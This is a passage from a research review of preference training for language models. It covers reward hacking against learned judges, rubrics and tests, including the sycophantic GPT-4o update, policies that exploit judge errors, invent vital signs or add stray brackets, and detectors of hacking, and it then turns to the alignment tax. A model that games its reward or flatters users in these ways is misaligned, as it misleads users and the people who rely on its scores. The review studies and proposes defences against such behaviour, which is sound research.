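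However, this penalty measured drift from the version of the policy that had written the current batch, because a model trained from scratch has no separate reference model. The penalty mattered because training reused each batch for several passes, during which the policy could move away from the answers it was learning from. Groups in which every answer failed had zero advantages, but they were still useful because the penalty pulled the policy back on later passes. In another version of the task, discarding groups with identical scores raised the error from 6.3% to 29.7%. Kaddour's GRPO runs were erratic, with final errors of 4.3%, 37.6% and 6.3% for one, two and four passes, so the figures depend heavily on the setup.

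A KL penalty therefore seems most useful when training reuses answers, which fits the results *A Comedy of Estimators* reports for training on old answers. But fresh answers don't prevent collapse if the sampler and trainer compute different probabilities for the same answer. The earliest collapse Ma and colleagues observed, at step 60, was in a run with one update per batch.

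## 2025 to 2026: reward hacking against learned judges, rubrics and tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic than the old one. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem partly to an added reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

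OpenAI's checks before release missed the sycophancy. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of quick approval as the new reward. OpenAI had already admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

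### Where a score can go wrong

A reward model learns from past choices between responses, so it can learn to reward any trait that correlates with being chosen. Since 2025 many developers have instead used rubrics for open-ended tasks such as medical advice. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

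Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for listing the signs of a heart attack and 2 for asking about medication. An answer that does the first two earns 8 of the 10 points, a score of 0.8. If the judge wrongly credits it with asking about medication, it scores 1.0. An answer that does all three but adds a dangerous falsehood also scores 1.0, even if the judge applies the rubric perfectly, because no criterion penalises falsehoods.

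Tests have similar gaps. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites test suites that accept programs written to pass only the visible tests, and answer checks that reward correct results reached by invalid reasoning.

Scores like these usually have an upper limit, which rules out the unlimited rewards that the heavy-tail theorem assumes. But a bounded score can still be wrong, and because GRPO magnifies small score differences within a group, one point awarded by mistake can decide which answer an update favours.

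### Judges that give credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in the reward.

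Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria the training judge had just started to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. They call this the exploitation rate.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% medical, 76% science | 92% in both |
| Exploitation rate, medical | Rises from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
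| Exploitation rate, science | Rises from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best score on HealthBench (medical runs) | 0.293 at step 200, then falls | 0.316 at the last checkpoint |

The exploitation rate can rise without the answers getting worse, because once a policy has made most of the real improvements it can, a larger share of any new credits will be mistakes. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, are better evidence of a decline. With the weak judge, the policy had lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain by step 450. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation on the medical questions.

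The team sorted 53,447 wrongly given credits by cause. In 36% of cases the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion, in 35% it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted something related but less specific than the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A better judge of the same type therefore gives the policy fewer errors to exploit, but they are of the same kinds.

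Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They add the rubric to the policy's instructions, sample answers, and compare the average log-probability per token of those answers with and without the rubric in the instructions. The difference estimates the KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it. It shrinks as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

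In all four main runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's own score kept rising until the end, or nearly the end, so it did not indicate when to stop training.

### Rubrics that leave things out

Using a strong judge didn't solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained medical model with the starting model, first with the rubric and then without it. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

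The likely reason is that a rubric can easily list what an answer should contain, but not every way it could mislead or ramble. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of all other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

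This evidence is correlational, since the team didn't train with reweighted rubrics to see whether the losses disappeared. The judges that gave verdicts without a rubric were also models, and the team had compared them with human experts only on individual criteria. Still, the same judges reversed their preference when the rubric was removed, which is hard to explain if the rubric captured the qualities they favoured without it.

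Two later papers describe ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy trains against a changing rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training, and presents this as a complement to measures taken during training.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the policy began to exploit them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a known bias to the reward. One judge scored the answer against the rubric. A second checked for a single irrelevant feature, such as particular words, and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. The first judge's score shows whether quality is improving, except where that judge's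 existing biases distort it.

Each of the eight runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using one of four biases and one of two datasets. Hacking appeared in six of them. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds of finding the feature in successful answers divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones, so a value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. The last column gives each model's score on a related benchmark: IFBench, a test of following instructions, for the first dataset and HealthBench for the second.

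| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking begins (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Without a planted bias, training raised the benchmark score from 31.7 to 33.3 on instructions and from 42.8 to 47.4 on health. All six hacking runs ended below these improved scores, and four ended below the starting model's score.

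Within each dataset, hacking began sooner when the feature already accompanied good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, so the policy soon produces it often enough to start earning the bonus. There were only six runs, and the pattern did not hold across the two datasets, since hacking with blessings on the health data began earlier than hacking with certain words on the instruction data, even though blessings had a lower odds ratio. Self-praise was the slowest hack to appear and did the most damage on both datasets, so a run that shows no hacking in its first few hundred steps can still be harmed by it later.

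Once hacking began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the set format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast the format spread.

General tests judged by other models did little to reveal the reward hacking. On Arena-Hard, which uses a model to compare answers, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, slightly more than the starting model's 10.3. The team suspects that the test's judge shares some of the preferences the policy learned to exploit.

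The same paper also describes an agent that searches training logs for the step where hacking starts by comparing early and late answers. It has access only to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. The best version found all six cases, and its estimates of the starting step were off by a total of 120 steps, mostly because of the slow-spreading format hack. Monitors that read each step in isolation missed three of the six. Each run contained only one planted bias, so real logs would probably be harder to read.

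### When training spreads a wrong answer

Some researchers report that training with verifiable rewards only preserves hacks the starting model already had, while others report that it amplifies them. *Wrong the Same Way* offers an explanation and a condition under which a KL penalty helps.

Suppose a test accepts both the correct answer and one wrong answer. Both get a reward of 1, so the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, exp(1/β), and their ratio stays the same as in the starting model. If one in eight accepted answers was wrong before training, one in eight will still be wrong afterwards, for any β.

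Real training departs from this because one set of parameters serves every prompt. Let V be the average reward on each prompt, and suppose that a share u of prompts accept the same wrong answer. Where the test accepts it, its advantage is 1 − V. Where the test rejects it, its advantage is −V. If the model gives this answer equally often on every prompt, and each prompt influences the others equally, the average push is

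u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V = u − V

Training therefore tends to amplify a wrong answer that passes on most prompts and to suppress one that passes on few. The push can also change sign during a run as the pass rate changes. With u at 75%, it is +0.25 when half of all answers pass, but −0.15 when 90% pass. In a real model, prompts have different weights, depending on how often the model gives the wrong answer on each and how strongly their gradients overlap.

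Li and colleagues tested this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. The task has only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. The test accepted one wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the total number of errors in the test fixed. At the start, hacks made up about 13% of accepted answers. The table shows how that share changed, averaged over ten runs.

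| Training method | Wrong answer accepted on 1 problem | Same wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, learning rate 0.001 | −10.4 points | +2.8 points |
| Exact gradients, learning rate 0.003 | −9.8 points | +60.0 points |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −10.3 points | +66.3 points |

The +2.8 is within measurement error, and only about half of those ten runs ended with a higher proportion of hacks than at the start. Much higher learning rates amplified even the isolated hacks. Whether hacking increases or decreases therefore depends on the learning rate as well as on sharing, but wherever training converged, hacking increased with the amount of sharing. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the effect of sharing disappeared.

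The KL penalty did harm when training without it would have removed the hacks. When the test accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, raising β to 0.3 restored the starting share of hacks and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. With hacks making up 13% of accepted answers, accuracy can't exceed about 87%, so the remaining loss of about five points presumably came from answers that the test rejects but the penalty kept likely. Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only when the starting model's mix of honest and hacked answers is better than the mix that training would reach.

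They also compared two ways of repairing a test, each removing the same number of errors. Removing the shared error left the model with 98.7% accuracy, while removing the scattered ones left it with 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The reward stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the difference in accuracy.

The team used a tiny model and planted the hacks during the model's earlier training. They present their explanation for the conflicting results on language models as a hypothesis, because nobody has yet measured how widely those models' hacks are shared.

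### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the idea that many hacks are sharp peaks in the proxy reward. For example, adding a few stray brackets to a wrong answer may raise a judge's score from 1 to 5 without changing the answer's true quality. If true quality changes smoothly between similar answers, a sudden jump in score between them must be an error.

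To avoid such peaks, the method maximises

average proxy reward − γ · (length of its gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. In a flat region, small changes to the parameters hardly affect the reward and the gradient stays small. Around a sharp peak, a small step is enough to make it large. The supporting theory shows that flatness in the parameters implies flatness across similar answers, which in turn lowers a minimum that sharp peaks place on the reward model's error.

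Calculating the penalty's gradient exactly would take a lot of computation, so the method approximates it. It computes the ordinary gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and takes the difference between the two. In one set of runs, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

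The proof assumes continuous actions and a meaningful distance between answers, and neither assumption fits language well. It also doesn't cover flat hacks, where the reward has no sharp peak to avoid. A reward model that steadily prefers longer answers may create one, and the method could even steer a policy towards it.

The main comparison used Qwen models on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the comparison would not have revealed any bias it had. The table gives win rates against reference answers. The team tuned the strength of each method and stopped every run early.

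| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every model size. The team repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with three reward models, and gradient regularisation's advantage was largest when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate reward model, reference resets did slightly better, which makes sense if an accurate reward model has fewer sharp errors to avoid.

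A second experiment trained models on grade-school mathematics. The reward came either from an exact check of the answer and its format or from a small language model acting as judge. The judge was given the correct answer, but policies learned to confuse it by adding excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The table gives true accuracy.

| Method | Exact check, 0.5 billion | Exact check, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
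|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When trained against the judge without regularisation, the larger model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. The KL penalty prevented this. When training used the exact check instead, the penalty brought no benefit and lowered the smaller model's score by eight points.

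### Choosing which answers experts should check

Another approach is to correct the judge before training against it. Experts can usually label only a few answers, and developers often take those answers from the starting model. If the judge's worst errors are in answers the starting model rarely writes, the labels won't reveal them.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove that the loss from training on a corrected judge instead of the true reward is at most

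(1 / 2β) · C · E

where β is the KL coefficient. E is the variance of the judge's remaining error on the kind of answers that the experts labelled. C is the largest ratio between the probability that some plausible trained policy gives an answer and the chance that the experts see that answer. C becomes huge if training could make an answer common but the experts almost never see it.

The paper's method, *envelope sampling*, makes C as small as possible. It gives each answer the highest probability that any plausible trained policy would give it, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. "Plausible" here means trained on a reward within a set distance of the current judge, a condition developers usually can't verify. Developers can draw such answers by training a policy against the uncorrected judge, sampling from it, and keeping less likely answers more often than likely ones. The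 experts therefore see what the judge's mistakes would produce.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tried this on a model that writes medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness and overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as blood pressure readings. A stronger model took the place of the experts, and another rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. The last two rows give the results after 128 DPO updates with each corrected judge.

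| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on the starting model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels from envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage in this case with eight well-chosen labels, but training against the judge barely raised quality above that of the starting model.

In the other test, which concerned sycophancy, a model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement. The model initially agreed with the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the judge would raise this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's usual answers still left the figure above 33%, but 256 labels from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. These are exact calculations with two possible answers per question,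 so they isolate the effect of the choice of labels and leave out the difficulties of real training.

### Allowing for errors in the reward

Developers can also train on the faulty score while allowing for error in it. A standard robust method chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too cautious. They instead minimise worst-case *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under whichever reward is correct.

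If the errors in the scores for one prompt add up to at most δ, the worst-case regret is

δ + (largest value of r(y) − δ · π(y)) − average proxy reward

The policy that minimises it puts most of its probability on the highest-scoring answer when δ is small, and shifts more to the next best answers as δ grows. In practice, the method adds a bonus to GRPO's rewards and increases δ as the policy's KL divergence from the reference model grows. The loss has no KL penalty.

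In tests on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged over five runs, the new method's gold reward peaked at 1.43. GRPO peaked at 1.27, PPO at 1.20, and the standard robust method at 0.79 at most. None of these runs had a KL penalty in the loss, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new method works better than a KL penalty.

The method also relies on the proxy ranking answers roughly correctly, because it hedges against errors in the size of the scores, not in their order. In the earlier example, a plain answer scores 0, a good one 1 and a hack 5. With δ = 2, the ideal policy always gives the hack. With δ = 20, it still gives the hack 48% of the time and the good answer only 28% of the time, compared with 39% for the good answer under the reference model. Even an unlimited δ would only make the three answers equally likely.

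### Is a KL penalty still needed?

One view is that a KL penalty can only limit the damage from a bad score. The penalty contains no information about which answers are good, and Gao and colleagues found that it improved the gold reward no more than early stopping did. In *Wrong the Same Way*, the penalty preserved hacks that training would otherwise have removed. *Pessimism's Paradox* reports more hacking after more conservative DPO training, though the evidence is fragile.

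The mathematics experiment with a small judge is the strongest evidence for keeping the KL penalty, since accuracy was 55.5% with it and 1.9% without it. The penalty also improved results on general instructions by 8.6 points at 3 billion parameters, even though the runs without it were stopped early too. Early stopping is therefore not always an adequate replacement for the penalty, even if tuning β gave the penalised runs more chances to do well.

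The condition that Li and colleagues propose reconciles most of these results. A penalty for moving away from the starting model is useful when that model solves 37.5% of problems and does not tend to add stray brackets, and the alternative is a policy that does little but fool the judge. When the check is accurate, the penalty mostly holds back improvement. It also gives little protection against faults the starting model already has, such as padding.

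When training against a learned judge or reward model, dropping the KL penalty without replacing it is a poor default. Gradient regularisation is the best-supported replacement so far, but published tests cover only models of up to 3 billion parameters. Keeping the penalty slows learning, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that it can also make a model's written reasoning a less faithful guide to its behaviour.

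## 2022 to 2026: which abilities preference training has cost

Preference training can weaken abilities that the reward doesn't measure, a loss known as the alignment tax. In 2022, for example, PPO made the InstructGPT models worse than GPT-3 on several public language tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a remedy called PPO-ptx, which keeps training the model on pretraining text during PPO. It maximises

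average of {reward − β · log[π(answer) / π_ref(answer)]} + γ · average of log π(pretraining text)

where γ sets the weight of the added term. This recovered much of the lost ground and hardly changed how often labelers preferred the model's answers. Raising β did not repair the losses.

Judging by the formula, this is probably because the KL penalty limits drift only on the prompts used in PPO, whereas the added term covers a much wider range of text. Those prompts all came from users of OpenAI's API, and more than 96% of InstructGPT's dataset was in English, so a larger β does little to protect translation.

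### Averaging the weights

PPO-ptx needs pretraining data, which many developers who fine-tune models lack. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, looked for remedies that work without it. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B for helpfulness and harmlessness by repeatedly sampling several answers to each prompt, keeping the one with the highest reward and fine-tuning on it. As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while performance on common-sense question answering improved at first and then fell.

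The remedy that worked best was to average the model's parameters from before and after preference training:

averaged model = (1 − a) · model before + a · model after

If a parameter was 0.40 before training and 0.60 after, a = 0.25 gives 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.45. Averaging needs no further training, so a developer can try many values of a after a single training run.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on changes to the parameters, distillation from the starting model, and LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. Every method reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others, and the result was similar against a KL penalty in PPO. Replaying up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data still did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks.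 This is consistent with the InstructGPT result, because replay can reduce the tax without being the best way to do so. Lin and colleagues note that their replayed text covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

Their explanation is that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, and the average can use both. This should help most in layers where chat and the older tasks need similar features. Averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the test scores. They therefore developed a version that gives each block of layers its own value of a, which improved the trade-off further, including on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

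### What DPO has cost

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) measured the alignment tax on two models already trained to follow instructions, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran DPO at β = 0.1 for three passes over about 43,000 preference pairs on either helpfulness or harmlessness. The table gives changes in percentage points.

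| Test | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | −2.6 | −3.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | −9.9 | −6.4 | −6.0 | −2.8 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | −2.1 | −3.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | −3.7 | −5.5 | −4.9 | 0.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | −8.6 | −8.3 | −0.2 | −3.3 |
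| Average | −5.4 | −5.4 | −2.3 | −1.5 |

Instruction-following scores fell in all four runs, while exam-knowledge scores fell little. Training on the same data lowered Llama's mathematics score by more than eight points but Qwen's by at most 3.3, so the loss measured on one model is a poor guide to the loss on another. The programming figures are rough because HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points.

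DPO can improve a model's mathematics when the preference pairs are about mathematics. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on such pairs. Its GSM8K score rose from 75.1% to 77.3%, but its scores fell from 58.9% to 57.2% on ARC and from 81.3% to 81.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

Yang and colleagues also compared how well variants of DPO preserve knowledge the model has recently learned. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the training sets of eight question-answering tests, then taught it to follow instructions, first by imitation and then with preference pairs. In the table, AlpacaEval 2 measures how well the model follows instructions.

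| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the eight tests | BoolQ (yes or no) | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After question-answering training | 3.4 | 85.0 | 74.2 | 94.0 |
| DPO | 11.6 | 83.8 | 73.0 | 93.9 |
| IPO | 7.6 | 85.1 | 74.9 | 94.3 |
| DPO-Positive | 9.4 | 81.4 | 63.2 | 93.7 |
| KTO | 8.0 | 76.2 | 44.5 | 93.4 |
| SimPO | 12.7 | 70.5 | 33.6 | 63.9 |
| R-DPO | 11.4 | 70.4 | 25.3 | 59.2 |
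| RoPO | 13.7 | 85.4 | 74.7 | 94.2 |

KTO learns from answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, and R-DPO corrects for length. RoPO, Yang and colleagues' own method, rotates and rescales the model's weight vectors without changing the angles between them. It is based on the theory that those angles encode knowledge and that DPO disturbs them.

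Ordinary DPO lowered scores by only 1.2 points on average. DPO-Positive lowered them more, even though it was designed to stop chosen answers from becoming less likely. IPO caused no loss but also produced the smallest gain in the new skill.

### Lost knowledge, lost format or refusal

A model can score lower on a test without having forgotten anything, because it may refuse to answer or may answer in a form that the scoring program can't parse.

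Scores below chance help to distinguish forgetting from a change in answer format. On BoolQ, a model that had forgotten everything but still answered yes or no would get about half the questions right by guessing, and one that always said no would get about 38%. The models trained with SimPO and R-DPO scored 33.6% and 25.3%. Forgetting alone can't easily explain scores this low. The most likely cause is that many answers were no longer a plain yes or no. The same models still scored 79% and 85% on PIQA, another test with two options.

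Refusals are a likely cause of lower test scores after safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety data by imitation and then DPO. With LoRA, the model's score on StrongReject, a test of resisting harmful requests, rose from 57% to 99.9%. Its score on GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions, fell from 22.9% to 10.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model was evidently failing to give a usable answer to many questions. It may also have known less science.

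Other results are ambiguous. DPO on the safety data cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.3% to 1.6%, but left its MMLU score almost unchanged at 73.4%. The model may have lost rare facts that MMLU doesn't test, or it may have said more often that it didn't know. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, though SimpleQA's grading scheme can count unattempted questions separately.

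### A collapse that was a scoring error

Yuan examined three narrow tasks in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*. Qwen3.5-4B first learned by imitation to answer questions about US company filings. Yuan then trained it for 180 steps on 549 synthetic preference pairs, using LoRA with 0.034% as many trainable parameters as the model has in total. The loss was DPO with an added likelihood term, and it averaged log-probabilities over each answer's tokens. In 378 pairs, the chosen answer was a long analysis and the rejected answer was a shortened copy with the figures and dates removed. In the other 171, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool.

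Each test had 160 questions. In the extraction test, the model had to report a company's stock symbol, a section number and a date. In the tool test, it had to write a software command in JSON. In the routing test, it had to give a request one of five fixed labels.

Yuan used equivalence testing, which is rare in this field. An ordinary significance test can miss a loss because the experiment was too small. In an equivalence test, researchers set a tolerance, here five points either way, and count the ability as preserved only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within it. Yuan required this of two intervals, one for variation between training runs and one for variation between test questions. At least seven of the eight runs also had to stay within five points.

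| Task | Before | After | Change | Interval across runs | Interval across questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 | −2.1 to +1.0 | −1.8 to +0.9 | Preserved |
| Tool calls | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.52 | −4.6 to −2.5 | −5.3 to −2.0 | Not shown to be preserved |
| Routing | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.16 | −35.7 to −24.7 | −34.9 to −25.5 | Large loss |

The tool task narrowly failed because five questions accounted for 28 of the 45 new errors over the eight runs. In 35 of the 45 errors, the model chose the right tool but wrote the wrong stock symbol.

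Yuan set the tests and the tolerance before the main study but after two pilot runs, which the main study repeats. The other six runs show almost the same changes (−0.2, −3.3 and −32.5 points). The repository became public only in October 2026, so outsiders can't confirm when Yuan made these choices.

In the first pilot run, measured extraction accuracy fell to 55% partway through training, mostly because the model had begun to write "1" where the scoring program required an exact match to "Item 1". This accounted for 69 of the 72 apparent errors, and accuracy was 98.1% when both forms were treated as equal. Yuan settled on the new scoring rule before the main runs, where it raised average accuracy at the same stage from 61.6% to 98.8%. The shortened answers had largely disappeared by the end of training. Whether such a change is harmless depends on the use, since a program that requires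 "Item 1" would still fail.

Routing still gets worse under more lenient scoring. At the end of training, 10.6% of routing outputs were invalid, often invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", and another 25.8% were valid labels that were wrong. Before training, only 6.25% of outputs were wrong for any reason, so at least 19 points of the loss came from choosing the wrong label.

Yuan suggests that routing declined most because its one-label answers are least like the long analyses that dominated the pairs. With only three tasks, other explanations fit equally well. Extraction had no preference pairs of its own, but at least half of its questions covered a company and section that also appeared in the training pairs, which may have protected it. Yuan also did no run without the likelihood term, used pairs that were unusually easy to tell apart, and tested only one small model.

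### Adding one preference after another

Developers often train a model on one kind of preference and later add another. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested whether the later training erases the earlier preference. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and LoRA on two preferences from each of four datasets, in both orders. They measured the share of held-out pairs for which the trained model favoured the chosen answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

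The last column of the table comes from the runs in the opposite order. It gives the score on the earlier preference after training on the later one alone.

| Trained first, then second | First preference, before and after second stage | Change | Second preference alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 66.1% → 55.4% | −10.7 | 38.1% |
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 67.0% → 61.4% | −5.6 | 41.1% |
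| Verbose, then coherent (HelpSteer2) | 86.1% → 80.1% | −6.0 | 45.3% |
| Coherent, then verbose (HelpSteer2) | 66.0% → 57.0% | −9.0 | 51.2% |
| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 67.3% → 57.4% | −9.9 | 51.4% |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6% → 95.9% | +0.3 | 73.5% |
| Honest, then instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 82.4% → 84.1% | +1.7 | 84.3% |
| Instruction-following, then honest (UltraFeedback) | 85.1% → 87.8% | +2.7 | 85.8% |

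The last column separates the losses from the gains. The earlier preference weakened whenever the later data alone had no effect on it or harmed it. A developer could test for this before adding a stage. The evidence comes from one run per order on a single model, and it covers preferences between fixed answers, not general abilities such as mathematics.

Bhandari and colleagues also looked for direct conflict between the two stages by measuring the cosine of the angle between their gradients. It ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, so the gradients were almost perpendicular even when the earlier preference weakened. Bhandari and colleagues suggest less direct causes, such as gradual drift or the absence of the earlier data.

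### Removing the part of an update that does harm

Sun and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that safety updates partly push against general abilities. To a first approximation, a small change Δ to the parameters changes the loss on some general task by

g_general · Δ

where g_general is the gradient of that loss. If the two are perpendicular, the change is zero. Their method, OGPSA, therefore subtracts from each safety gradient whatever part lies along the general gradients. If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the general one points along (1, 0), the update uses (0, 4).

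The method computes two general gradients, one on helpfulness data and one on truthfulness data, from about 200 examples each. It recalculates them every few steps because they change as the model changes. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO on safety data.

| Method | Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 1.9 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
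| DPO | 97.7 | 0.3 | 66.2 | 41.2 |
| DPO with LoRA | 87.4 | 0.6 | 69.6 | 59.0 |
| DPO, then weight averaging | 73.2 | 1.3 | 70.4 | 63.4 |
| DPO with general data mixed in | 57.3 | 2.6 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| DPO with OGPSA | 85.9 | 3.1 | 71.6 | 63.8 |

OGPSA and mixing in general data preserved general abilities about equally well, but OGPSA kept most of the safety gain, while mixing removed almost all of it. In InstructGPT, by contrast, adding pretraining text hardly affected labelers' preferences. The two mixtures aren't comparable, because Sun and colleagues added 10,000 general preference examples to 10,000 safety examples, while InstructGPT's extra term used ordinary text and had its own adjustable weight.

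It is less clear that OGPSA works for the stated reason. If safety and general gradients were as close to perpendicular as those Bhandari and colleagues measured, the subtraction would remove at most about 3% of an update and should have little effect. The two teams compared different losses and sets of parameters, so both findings may hold. But preserving old abilities does not explain why OGPSA also raised SimpleQA above its starting value, or why it improved StrongReject from 63.6 to 72.6 on Qwen.

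### What predicts a loss

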